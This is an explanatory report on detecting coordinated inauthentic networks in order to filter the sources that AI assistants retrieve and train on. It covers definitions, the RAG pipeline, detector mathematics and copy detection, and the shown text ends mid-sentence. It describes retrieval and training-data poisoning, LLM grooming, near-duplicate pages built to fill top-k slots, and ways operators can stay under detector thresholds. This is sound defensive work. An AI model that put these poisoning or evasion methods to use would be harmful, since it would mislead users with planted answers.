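# Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior as a Filter for AI Retrieval and Training Sources

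## Coordinated inauthentic behavior, retrieval and where a filter would act

Coordinated inauthentic behavior means accounts or websites acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, when it announced further action against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that had used the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, 2026). To find these networks, platforms and academic researchers now look for accounts that act alike, at the same times, on the same material.

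These methods may have a second use in AI assistants. An assistant answers partly from web pages it fetches when someone asks a question and partly from text its language model was trained on. Someone who secretly runs a hundred websites can try to get content into both. A source filter removes, down-weights or merges sources before a model uses them to answer or is trained on them. A source may be a website, a publishing account or a single document. Whether signs of coordination are a sound basis for such a filter depends on what those signs show and where in the system the filter acts.

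### Why platforms judge behavior

Meta's policy page *Inauthentic Behavior* currently defines inauthentic behavior as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, Pages or Groups controlled by the same person or people, who aim to deceive Meta or its users or to escape enforcement of its rules. Coordinated inauthentic behavior is a particularly sophisticated form of this, in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic.

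The definition has changed in ways that matter for AI sources. The 2018 version covered groups of pages or people who worked together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. A 2019 version also required fake accounts to be central. A later version, still visible in the policy page's change log, added that the operators must "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current text doesn't include that condition, so it could cover a network that uses false identities to sell a food supplement as well as one that promotes a war.

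None of these versions depends on whether the posts are true. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters shared it. Facebook objected to campaigns concealing the organization behind them, faking popularity or trustworthiness, and evading enforcement. Content is also an unreliable signal, according to a Facebook report quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, because deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience and real people unwittingly repost the campaigns' memes.

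The content that a coordinated network shares may reveal little about the operation. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian-run network of 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts that targeted Armenia's parliamentary elections in June 2026. To gain credibility, the network repeatedly boosted authentic news articles that suited its aims. A fact-checker could have judged all of those articles accurate without detecting the operation.

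A source filter that uses the platforms' approach shares its limits. A finding of coordinated inauthentic behavior concerns who is behind a source, not whether any given sentence there is false. A filter that relied on such findings alone would discard accurate pages from a hidden network and keep inaccurate ones from a sincere but mistaken author.

Detectors measure coordination, whether or not it is honest. Mannocci and colleagues list activism, boycotts, protests and the emergency communications of democratic institutions among the legitimate forms of coordination. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) reproduces a Slate passage in which the legal scholar evelyn douek called coordination and authenticity "not binary states but matters of degree". An automatic filter has to set a cutoff, whereas a platform can hand a borderline network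 to its investigators.

### How a web page reaches an answer

Most assistants that consult the web use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they fetch documents and give them to a language model along with the question. A page goes through five steps in this process.

The process begins with the crawl, in which a program follows links and downloads pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) explains that site owners can influence the crawl with a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, though crawlers can ignore it. Owners can also provide a sitemap, which lists the site's pages so that a crawler can collect them quickly. Page design also matters. The crawler of Common Crawl, a large public web archive, does not run JavaScript, so it misses any text that a page loads that way.

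The system then builds an index, a searchable store of what the crawler brought back. In the standard design that Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, set out, an encoder *E* turns every document *D*ᵢ into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question *q* arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector too. For the ranking, a similarity function σ scores each document against the question, and the retriever *R* returns the *k* documents with the highest scores:

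*R*(*q*, *D*) = the top *k* documents by σ(*E*(*q*), *E*(*D*ᵢ))

These documents go into the model's context, the text that it has before it as it writes. The model *F* then produces the answer *y* from the question, the retrieved documents and an instruction prompt *P*:

*y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*)

The score in the first formula depends only on the question and one document, not on how that document compares with others or who published it. If *k* is five and someone puts nearly the same well-matched page on five domains, that publisher can take all five places unless the system separately removes near-copies. The model then has what look like five sources in agreement. Commercial search engines rank on many more signals, but this basic weakness is why coordination matters for retrieval. People who deliberately exploit it plant poisoned documents, which are written to make the model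 give an answer they have chosen.

Training data also starts with a crawl. Common Crawl publishes a release of roughly two billion items each month, and many developers build their training data from these releases. A developer typically removes duplicates, filters the text and scores it for quality. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, after which the model no longer uses the original documents. It can repeat what it learned without retrieving a source, so the reader has no citation to check.

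Mistakes are also easier to fix in retrieval than in training. An operator can block a bad domain when the system answers a query. DFRLab says the only fix for text already in the weights is a full and very expensive retraining. That may be too strong, since further training can change how a model answers without erasing what it memorized, and DFRLab notes that the alignment of chat models obscures their raw behavior. Still, there is no equally simple way to remove a single domain's influence from the weights.

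### Four places to filter

A filter at the crawl stage decides which sites the crawler visits. It uses few resources and protects every later stage. But it acts before the text is collected, so it has to rely on the domain name, its registration, the sitemap and anything found on earlier visits. If the crawler skips a site by mistake, a reviewer may have no copy to examine later.

The index is a better place for a coordination detector. It holds pages from many sites, often with the dates they appeared, and a detector needs that breadth and history to distinguish a repeated pattern from a coincidence. However, comparing every page with every other quickly becomes impractical as the index grows.

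The retrieved set, the few documents returned for one question, is small enough for a filter to compare them slowly and carefully, and a mistake affects one answer rather than the whole collection. But so few documents provide little history. Even if they are near-copies, they provide almost no evidence of whether their publishers regularly work together. Most of the defenses that Tran and colleagues survey act at or near this stage. Some make the retriever harder to manipulate, while others demote suspicious documents in a second ranking or discard bad evidence while the model writes. Another group traces a bad answer back to the responsible source.

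Filtering the training corpus allows the most time, because the filter can run over the whole collection before training begins. Meta reports that it already filters training data to exclude "content from known influence operations and espionage-linked sources". The word "known" suggests that the filter relies on networks investigators have already identified rather than on detecting new ones. If the filter lets a network through or removes a legitimate publisher, the error lasts until the next training run.

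Wherever a filter acts, its operators must also decide what to do with the sources a detector flags. Removal is the simplest response and the harshest. Down-weighting keeps a source but ranks it lower or samples it less often in training. Merging counts a group of near-identical documents as one. Labelling leaves the documents in place and adds a note for the model or the reader, for instance that six of the pages appear to have one owner. Platforms have a similar range of options. For inauthentic behavior that does not amount to a coordinated campaign, Gleicher listed temporary restrictions, warnings, down-ranking and removal. For domestic campaigns built on fake accounts, Facebook removed every account, Page and group directly involved.

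Merging copies is safer than removing them when the copies are legitimate. Suppose forty newspapers print the same news agency story under license. This is syndication, the licensed or openly arranged republication of one text by many outlets, and it can look much like a propaganda network to a detector. Removing all forty copies loses the story, while merging them keeps it and counts it once, which is roughly the right weight for it as evidence. Merging requires only a judgment that the copies are not independent, whereas removal also requires a judgment that something is wrong with them. Merging does little good in a data void, a topic on which little reliable material exists, because the one remaining copy of a planted story may still be the only thing to retrieve.

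### Two reasons to want a filter

LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of material so that language models will retrieve it or train on it. The term comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a study of the Pravda network, a large group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material. The sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, from which the researchers inferred that the likeliest audience was machines. They offered two other motives, compatible with the first: saturating the internet so that more people come across the material, and making people believe a claim because they meet it in several apparently separate places. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) gives some further support for the idea that such actors are targeting AI, since it describes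 Russia-linked actors trying to bias AI training data by poisoning it. This evidence concerns motive and doesn't establish whether grooming works. Routine removal of duplicates ought to catch mass duplication, although, as the American Sunlight Project pointed out, developers disclose little about how they clean their data.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the commercial counterpart to grooming: writing and placing web content so that AI assistants will cite it or recommend what it promotes. It grew out of search engine optimization, which developed in the 1990s to help websites rank higher in search results. Much of it is harmless, such as a manufacturer rewriting a product page so that a machine can extract the specifications. It becomes closer to coordinated inauthentic behavior when the manufacturer, or an agency it pays, runs a dozen supposedly independent review sites. The American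 Sunlight Project distinguished grooming from ordinary optimization by malign intent, but intent can't be observed directly on a web page. Facebook had the same difficulty judging its users' intent. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, described spammers who looked at first like political operatives because they used political themes to draw people to pages full of ads.

### Measuring a filter

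Two of the usual measures concern a model's answers, and two concern the sources that a filter flags. An invented example illustrates all four. A document collection draws on 1,000 sources, 50 from a deceptive network and 950 legitimate. The filter flags 59 sources, 40 from the network and 19 legitimate. A tester asks the model 100 questions for which the network has planted answers. The model gives the planted answer to 70 of them without the filter and to 20 with it. The tester then removes the planted documents and asks 200 ordinary questions. The model gets 160 right without the filter and 154 with it.

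| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted questions on which the model gives the planted answer | 70% without the filter, 20% with it |
| Clean accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly when nobody has planted anything | 80% without the filter, 77% with it |
| False-positive rate | Share of legitimate sources that the filter wrongly flags | 19 of 950, or 2% |
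| Precision | Share of flagged sources that really belong to a deceptive network | 40 of 59, or about 68% |

The last two rows describe the same 19 mistakes, which make up only 2% of the 950 legitimate sources (the false-positive rate) but nearly a third of the 59 flagged ones. Precision falls as deceptive sources become rarer. If the same 50 deceptive sources were among 10,000, and the filter kept its 2% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag 199 legitimate sources along with the 40 from the network, and precision would drop to about 17%. The second case is probably closer to the open web, where most sites belong to no deceptive network.

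A low attack success rate can hide this. The results on the tester's 100 questions would be just as good if the filter had removed a large part of the local press, and clean accuracy would fall only if some of the ordinary questions depended on that coverage.

### The signals

A detector compares traces, which are records of activity such as a shared link, a title or a posting time. Account clustering groups accounts, or by extension websites, whose traces are unusually alike. It usually relies on a similarity network, a graph whose nodes are accounts, sites or documents and whose edges show how alike their traces are. Temporal synchrony means that matching actions repeatedly occur within a time window, the longest gap that still counts as acting together. Cross-posting is the appearance of the same text, link or image on several accounts or sites. Newspapers that publish under their own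 names can routinely show clustering, synchrony and cross-posting because they subscribe to the same news agency.

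## How coordination detectors work

Most published detectors use much the same method to turn these signals into a list of suspicious groups. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out the standard version in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and tested it on five Twitter datasets. They assumed that unconnected people act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The method doesn't need labelled examples of honest and deceptive accounts.

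In a hypothetical example, news outlet A publishes 10 stories in a day and outlet B publishes 8. Seven of B's stories match stories from A, and the two versions of each story appear within ten minutes of each other.

### From traces to clusters

The analyst first chooses a trace based on a guess about how a hidden network would behave. Someone promoting a website might have many accounts share links to it, so the analyst would compare links. Pacheco and colleagues chose a different trace for each collection: account names that passed from one account to another, images, sequences of hashtags, retweets and posting times. For A and B the trace is a published story. The analyst also sets aside accounts with too little activity to judge, which in the retweet study meant those with fewer than ten retweets.

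Next, the analyst draws a bipartite network, with accounts on one side and traces on the other, and connects each account to every trace it left. Account A connects to 10 stories and account B to 8. They share 7, so the network has 11 different stories in total.

The third step, projection, removes the stories and connects the outlets directly, weighting each connection by how much the two outlets' stories overlap. In the resulting similarity network, two outlets can be connected even if neither follows the other and they have never been in contact.

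Many pairs of accounts overlap a little, so the analyst drops the weak edges. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 1% of edges by weight when they compared images, and the top 0.5% for retweets and posting times. A percentage cutoff like this always leaves some edges, even if nobody in the collection coordinated.

Finally, an algorithm looks for clusters among the remaining edges. The simplest method finds connected components, which are groups in which a chain of edges links any member to any other. But if outlet A has a strong edge to outlet B, and B has one to outlet C, this method puts all three in one cluster even if A and C have no story in common. Other algorithms look for groups whose members are more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network.

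Pacheco and colleagues recommended inspecting the clusters by hand, because the method doesn't show whether the coordination is malicious. Among accounts posting about the Hong Kong protests, they found three clusters that shared the same images, one supporting the protesters and two opposing them. In a day of tweets from before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest group was 404 accounts that had called for stricter gun laws through the same app. Mannocci and colleagues treat working out who the accounts are and what they intend as a separate task, which they call characterization.

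### Measuring similarity

Jaccard similarity is the number of traces that two accounts share, divided by the number of different traces they left between them:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*| = |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|)

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. For outlets A and B, it is 7 / (10 + 8 − 7) = 7/11, or about 0.64. If the analyst keeps every edge above 0.5, A and B stay connected.

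But if five of the seven matches are wire copy syndicated by a news agency, they may show only that A and B have the same supplier. The Jaccard similarity is still 0.64 because the formula gives every story equal weight. Without the wire copy, A has 5 stories, B has 3 and they share 2, so the similarity falls to 2/6, or 0.33, and the analyst drops the edge.

An analyst can rarely pick out every such story by hand. The usual remedy is to give popular items less weight automatically, with a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use a version in which *N* is the number of accounts and *n*ⱼ is the number that used item *j*:

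idfⱼ = ln(1 + *N*/*n*ⱼ)

Multiplying this by *c*ₐⱼ, the number of times account *a* used the item, gives the weight *x*ₐⱼ. Each account's weights, one for each item, form a vector. The similarity of accounts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *x*ₐⱼ*x*ᵦⱼ / (√Σⱼ *x*ₐⱼ² × √Σⱼ *x*ᵦⱼ²), where *x*ᵦⱼ is the weight for account *b*

Suppose the collection covers 1,000 outlets. Each wire story ran in 400 of them, the other two shared stories ran only in A and B, and no other outlet carried the stories that A and B don't share. A wire story has a weight of ln(3.5), about 1.3, while each story exclusive to A and B has a weight of ln(501), about 6.2. Because the formula multiplies A's weight by B's, each exclusive story adds about 25 times as much to the numerator as a wire story.

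| Measure | All seven matches exclusive to A and B | Five of the seven are wire copy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, counting every story | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Jaccard, without wire copy | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Cosine with TF-IDF weights | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Jaccard and cosine similarity scores are not directly comparable, so each measure needs its own cutoff. Correcting for an item's popularity also helps because, as Pacheco and colleagues point out, it isn't suspicious for many accounts to mention the same celebrity.

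### The time window

These figures also depend on the ten-minute time window, which the analyst chooses. If only three of the seven pairs appeared within a minute of each other, a one-minute window would lower the unweighted Jaccard similarity to 3/15, or 0.20. If B's eighth story matched one that A published five hours earlier, a six-hour window would count all eight matches and raise the similarity to 8/10, or 0.80.

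A time window that is too short misses slower coordination and leaves few matches to compare, while one that is too long links accounts that found the same popular material independently. Pacheco and colleagues chose 30 minutes to detect coordinated cryptocurrency promotion because shorter windows gave far fewer matches and windows as long as a day gave many false ones. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested windows from ten seconds to a day and found that the right length varies between campaigns.

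Longer time windows require more computation because they contain more pairs of actions to compare. Weber and Falzon (2021), in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, searched 1.5 million tweets about the 2020 Republican National Convention for accounts that had retweeted the same posts. The search took less than five minutes with ten-second windows and nearly nine hours with fifteen-minute ones.

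The position of the windows can matter too. If an analyst divides the day into fixed ten-minute windows, stories posted at 11:58 and 12:03 fall into different windows and don't count as a match. Overlapping windows reduce this problem but require more computing. Merging the results from many windows can also create false connections. Weber and Falzon give the example of an account that acts with a second account early in the data and with a third much later, for a different reason. The merged network puts all three in one community, although the second and third may have nothing to do with each other.

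A detector can also work without a fixed time window. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gives each match a weight that decays exponentially as the gap between the two actions grows. A match after an hour still counts, but less than one after a minute.

### What coincidence would produce

High similarity can still be a coincidence. To check, an analyst can use a null model, which describes how the accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. The analyst generates many random datasets from the model and counts how many contain a match at least as strong as the real one. That proportion is the p-value, and a small one means that coincidence, as the model defines it, is a poor explanation for the match.

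Pacheco and colleagues left this for future work in 2020. Mannocci and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacked well-defined null models, but two papers from October 2026 propose detailed ones.

Silva and colleagues randomize who used what. They start with a list of every use of every item and the account responsible, then keep the accounts in place and shuffle the items. Every account remains as active as before and every item as popular, but any agreement between accounts is now accidental. Full shuffling is slow, so in practice they approximate it by drawing items at random from the list. If β of *B* random draws give a similarity at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is

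*p* = (1 + β) / (1 + *B*)

In data from a Cuban information operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same cosine similarity between their hashtags, about 0.74. With *B* set to 100,000, one pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the other above 0.9. The second pair was much more active, and very active accounts use so many popular hashtags that they overlap heavily by chance. For two equally active accounts in these data, the typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses each to more than 0.9 at 500. A single similarity cutoff would therefore flag many busy accounts that have no connection.

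Other null models randomize when accounts acted. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four of these. The first scatters each account's actions evenly over the whole period of the data, and the second over the period when that account was active. The third keeps the date of each action but redraws the hour from the account's usual daily pattern, so two accounts don't look coordinated just because both post at breakfast. The fourth draws each action's time from the times when any account acted on the same item, so a rush to share a viral post is treated as normal.

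The choice of model can change whether A and B look coordinated. If both outlets posted at random times of day, their versions of a story would appear within ten minutes of each other only about 1.4% of the time, and the chance of that happening for seven shared stories in a row would be less than one in a trillion. But if five of the seven are wire copy, and 90% of the outlets that carried each one posted it within the same ten minutes, the result is different. Under the fourth model, A and B would have about a one in three chance of matching on all five, so those matches would be unremarkable.

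That leaves the two stories that only A and B posted. If posting times were random, the chance of both matching would be about one in 5,000. But the fourth model can draw only from the two times at which A and B posted each story, so no random draw can produce a wider gap than the real one. The p-value is therefore 1, which means that the model that handles wire copy best gives no weight to the most suspicious evidence. Silva and colleagues' settings would also exclude both stories, because they drop any item used by fewer than ten accounts. The evidence at first suggested near-certain coordination, but now consists of two unexplained matches, which are enough to justify watching A and B for longer but not enough to act on.

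Results on real data are just as sensitive to this choice. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä looked at 26 known operations and up to seven kinds of action in each. Their theory predicted that detection would be easy in 84% of these cases under the first null model and 36% under the fourth. They also found unusually dense groups of accounts in almost every case, but in many cases the group bore little relation to the known operation. A dense group is therefore weak evidence of coordination unless the analyst has ruled out ordinary reasons for it.

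### Combining several traces

A group may coordinate on links but not on hashtags, or the reverse. A multilayer network represents the same accounts in several layers, and the edges in each layer show one kind of trace. For A and B, the network could have one layer for their stories, another for the links in those stories and a third for images.

The simplest way to use the layers is to merge them into one network. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues keep them separate when building the network, for three reasons. Different actions mean different things, since a repost usually amplifies a message while a reply may dispute it. Actions also happen at different speeds. Finally, an operator could hide coordinated hashtags in a merged network by having the accounts like many random posts.

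The method builds on a formula that Mark Newman devised for scientists who write papers together. A paper with *n* authors adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the connection between any two of them, so a paper with many authors adds little. When the formula is applied to outlets without weighting by time, a story that only two outlets carried adds 1 to their connection, and a wire story that 400 outlets carried adds 1/399. For outlets A and B, which share seven stories, the connection has a weight of 7 if no other outlet carried any of them and about 2.01 if five of them are such wire stories.

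Silva and colleagues calculate a p-value for each kind of trace, then either keep the smallest or multiply them. If two outlets have a p-value of 0.05 for links and another of 0.05 for images, keeping the smallest gives 0.05 and multiplying gives 0.0025. Multiplying can therefore detect a combination of signals that are each too weak to stand out alone, but it can also count the same evidence twice. A wire story often arrives with its photographs, so two subscribers that publish it would match on both text and images for a single innocent reason. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators are not independent and that the product is no longer a properly calibrated p-value.

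Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä show that combining *M* independent layers of equal strength multiplies the signal by *M* but the random variation by only √*M*. The weakest signal a detector can find therefore shrinks by a factor of √*M*, so four layers would halve it. The gain was smaller in their data, where a typical pair of accounts overlapped in only about 1.3 of the seven layers and different members of an operation coordinated in different ways.

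### Facebook's lockstep detectors

Lockstep detectors look for groups of accounts that repeatedly act together. Facebook was using them several years before it introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior". It published the designs of two, CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, which mainly targeted spam and fake popularity.

CopyCatch looked for dishonest Likes on Facebook Pages using only Facebook's records of who had liked which Page and when (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013). It searched for groups of at least *n* users who had all liked the same *m* or more Pages, with the group's Likes for each Page falling inside one time window. Each Page had its own window, so a group could like one Page in January and another in July and still match. A looser version let users miss some of the Pages.

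No known algorithm can find all such groups efficiently, so CopyCatch started from randomly chosen Likes and repeatedly adjusted the set of Pages and the timing of the windows to take in more suspicious Likes. Beutel and colleagues ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes, using a cluster of more than 1,000 machines. Facebook kept its real settings secret, but the paper gives an example with 20 users, 5 Pages and a one-week window. Under those settings, someone with 1,000 accounts could use all of them to Like four Pages at once. On each further Page, that person could use no more than 19 accounts in a week without creating a group that CopyCatch was designed to catch.

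Facebook's staff checked 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand and found that the Likes in all of them had been obtained deceptively. Only five clusters came from fake accounts, while thirteen came from malicious browser extensions and most of the rest from stolen passwords or other malware. Many of the accounts acting in lockstep therefore belonged to real people who may not have known what their accounts were doing. Facebook removed some of these accounts' recent Likes and blocked them from liking Pages for a month.

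SynchroTrap extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe each action by its user, its time and an associated object. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. SynchroTrap calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two users from their matching actions, as in the example of A and B. It drops pairs below a threshold and takes the connected components as clusters.

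Facebook used SynchroTrap in five settings. For logins and photo uploads, the object was the user's IP address. For Page Likes, app installations and Instagram follows, it was the Page, app or account. Comparing only users who shared an object made the calculation manageable, although the daily records for each setting still amounted to terabytes.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's other defenses had missed about 1.9 million of them. The company's security team checked random samples of the flagged accounts and confirmed at least 99% as malicious in every setting. Precision was this high partly because Facebook discarded any cluster of fewer than about 200 accounts.

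It also depended partly on private data such as IP addresses. In one campaign, 450 accounts promoting diet pills uploaded their photos from a small set of addresses over a week. Pacheco and colleagues worked outside the platform, so they had to rely on what accounts had posted and the names they used.

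## What carries over from accounts to web sources

SynchroTrap grouped Facebook accounts by the IP addresses they used, which Facebook had in its own server logs. An AI company has no such logs for other people's websites, but it can collect the pages, public records about domains and hosting, and the times of its own crawler's visits. Coordination detection transfers to the web only if this data can replace a platform's records, and if unconnected websites act independently enough for a match to be evidence of coordination.

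### Substitutes for a platform's records

| What a platform has | What a crawler can collect instead | How far to trust the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and devices | Analytics and advertising identifiers in a page's code | Good evidence when two sites share one, since the same account then usually collects their traffic data or ad income. A web agency or a copied template can also cause a match, and an operator can avoid one by opening separate accounts. |
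| Users' IP addresses | The address of the server that hosts the site | Weak alone, because hosting companies put many unrelated customers on one address. |
| Account creation times | Domain registration dates | Hard to forge, but an operator can buy an old domain. Privacy services often hide the owner's name. |
| Exact post times | Claimed publication dates and the crawler's first visit | A publisher can claim any date. The first visit shows only that the page existed by then. |
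| Likes, reposts and follows | Links between sites | Easy to collect, but honest sites link to each other and a careful operator can leave links out. |
| Text and images | The same text and images | Nearly as good as the platform's copy, though innocent copying is common. |

Facebook keeps its own login records, so a user can't easily alter them. But a website's operator writes almost everything that a crawler collects, including the date at the top of an article. The main exceptions are the crawler's own log and records kept by third parties, such as the domain's registration date.

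Timing is the signal that carries over least well to web sources. If a crawler visits two news sites once a day, an analyst can't tell whether they published a story ten minutes or ten hours apart without trusting the sites' claimed dates. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) warned in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* that occasional snapshots can also miss updates altogether. They added that a slow copier can look independent and an independent site that updates slowly can look like a copier.

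Text carries over best, but it most strains the assumption of independence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles for near-copies at other outlets and found them for 18.9%. A filter that treated shared text as suspicious would therefore flag about a fifth of the news. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so lacked many articles' matches. Of 150 matching pairs that they classified, 52 were news agency copy, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, eight reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

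### Accounts on content platforms

Many pages that AI systems retrieve come from accounts on platforms such as Medium, Substack or YouTube. The domain registration date, the server and usually the analytics identifiers of these pages belong to the platform, so they can't be used to identify who runs an account. A domain-level filter would have to accept or reject every author on the platform together.

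In other ways these accounts are easier to judge than independent websites. The platform normally stamps each post with a time that the author can't change, so synchronized posting is more reliable evidence of coordination. The platform also holds the logins and IP addresses, although an AI company would need the platform's cooperation to use them.

Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 Twitter accounts linked by names that had passed between them. When a user takes a name that someone else used before, old mentions of that name lead to the new holder. Someone who buys an expired domain gains a similar advantage, because links from other sites still point to it. A filter that relies on a source's past reputation therefore needs to detect when the source has changed owners.

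### Why copies are weaker evidence

Coordination matters even if nobody has checked a single claim, because copied sources are not independent evidence. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. Each source favors it by 1.5 to 1, meaning that the source is one and a half times as likely to publish the claim if it is true as if it is false. For *n* independent sources, Bayes' rule gives

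odds = (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

Five independent sources bring the odds to 0.84, or a probability of about 46%. But suppose four of them copied the fifth and would have repeated its claim whether or not it was true. The copies then add no evidence, so the odds are 1.5/9, or a probability of about 14%. A system that treated the copies as independent sources would overestimate the probability by more than 30 percentage points, and one more copy would raise its estimate above 50%.

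Many real cases fall between these two. Two newspapers may work from the same press release while each makes some calls of its own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much such reports should count in a model where each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports with a common origin count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are pure copies. They count as 1.70 if the correlation between their being correct is 0.3, and as 1.27 if it is 0.6. In the example above, the same model gives a probability of about 19% for five reports with a correlation of 0.3, and adding more reports from that origin would barely raise it.

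Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derived a similar ceiling and tested the effect with a language model. The model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies and produced up to 32 estimates from each memo. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained the true figure 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32. The problem disappeared when 16 estimates came from 16 different memos.

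Bara also proved that text alone can't always distinguish copying from independent agreement. When two sources, each 70% reliable, support a claim that is otherwise as likely to be true as false, the right probability is 70% if one copied the other and about 84% if neither did. Their text may be identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the text must be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them. Similar wording is still useful evidence, but it can mislead. In Bara's test of a method that grouped reports by wording, changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of true origins changed it by only 0.04.

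This is a good theoretical reason to look beyond text to ownership and timing. Those signals also have limits, since publishers can lie about where their material came from, and two outlets with different owners may rely on the same source without naming it.

Language models often fail to correct for copying. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three outlets ran the same text. For Phi-4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found a related bias. When the documents did not conflict, models favored paraphrases of the same evidence over independent evidence.

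Newer models can do much better if they are told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave several models the exact degree of dependence, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the correct probability almost every time. Telling these two models to count each source only once made their answers worse unless the reports were pure copies, because the rule discarded real evidence. No one can give a model such exact information on the open web, but a coordination detector might supply a rough version.

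### Inferring copying from shared errors

Database researchers studied this problem long before AI assistants searched the web. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava asked in *Integrating Conflicting Data* how to choose between conflicting claims when some websites copy from others without saying so. They proposed looking for shared errors. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the right answer but rarely on the same wrong one. Berti-Equille and colleagues compared this to how teachers catch pupils who copy on a multiple-choice quiz.

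Let ε be the chance that a source gets a fact wrong when working alone, *n* the number of possible wrong answers and *c* the share of a copier's facts that it copies. The chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is

- ε²/*n* if they are independent
- *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n* if one copies the other.

Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8 for their main test on real data. With those values, the chance of a shared error is 0.0004 if the sources are independent and 0.16 if one copies the other, so each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. A shared correct answer multiplies them by 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5. If an analyst starts with a 20% probability that one source copies the other, a single shared error raises it to 99%, while ten shared correct answers raise it to 61%. TF-IDF also gives rare items more weight, but it does not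 account for whether they are true.

The analyst doesn't know at the start which answers are wrong, so Dong and colleagues estimate who copied whom, hold a vote in which copied answers count for less, and use the winning answers to improve their estimate of the copying. They repeat this until the results settle. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about everyone, while sources 4 and 5 mostly copy from source 3, which makes several mistakes. A simple majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong.

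The new method at first gives an 87% probability that sources 1 and 2 are connected, because they agree on three researchers. Once the first vote indicates that those shared answers are correct, the probability falls to 18%. The method then gets four of the five researchers right, or all five if it also gives more weight to accurate sources.

Dong and colleagues also tried to work out who wrote the books listed by 877 online bookstores. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting was right for 71, and allowing for copying raised this to 83. The best version also considered each store's accuracy and the similarity between author lists, and was right for 89.

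News and propaganda sites are harder to compare than bookstores. An author list is one fact with a definite answer, but an article contains many claims that a program must first extract. A network that reposts accurate news, as the one targeting Armenia's elections did, may leave few shared errors. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copy detection based on shared errors is ineffective when sources copy from a good source. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) explains that checking every shared fact for every pair of sources is also too slow on large collections.

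Copiers can also disguise themselves. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, Dong and colleagues found that even 1,000 plain copiers of a bad source could not get one false value accepted. But six were enough if the copiers took only half their other values from the bad source and chose the rest at random. If the bad source was accurate about everything else and the others copied 80% of its values, four were enough.

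### Discounting or deleting

Dong and colleagues discounted copied votes instead of deleting the copiers, because a copier may check some of what it copies or add facts of its own. In their method, the first source to support a value gets one full vote. Each later source *S* gets a vote of

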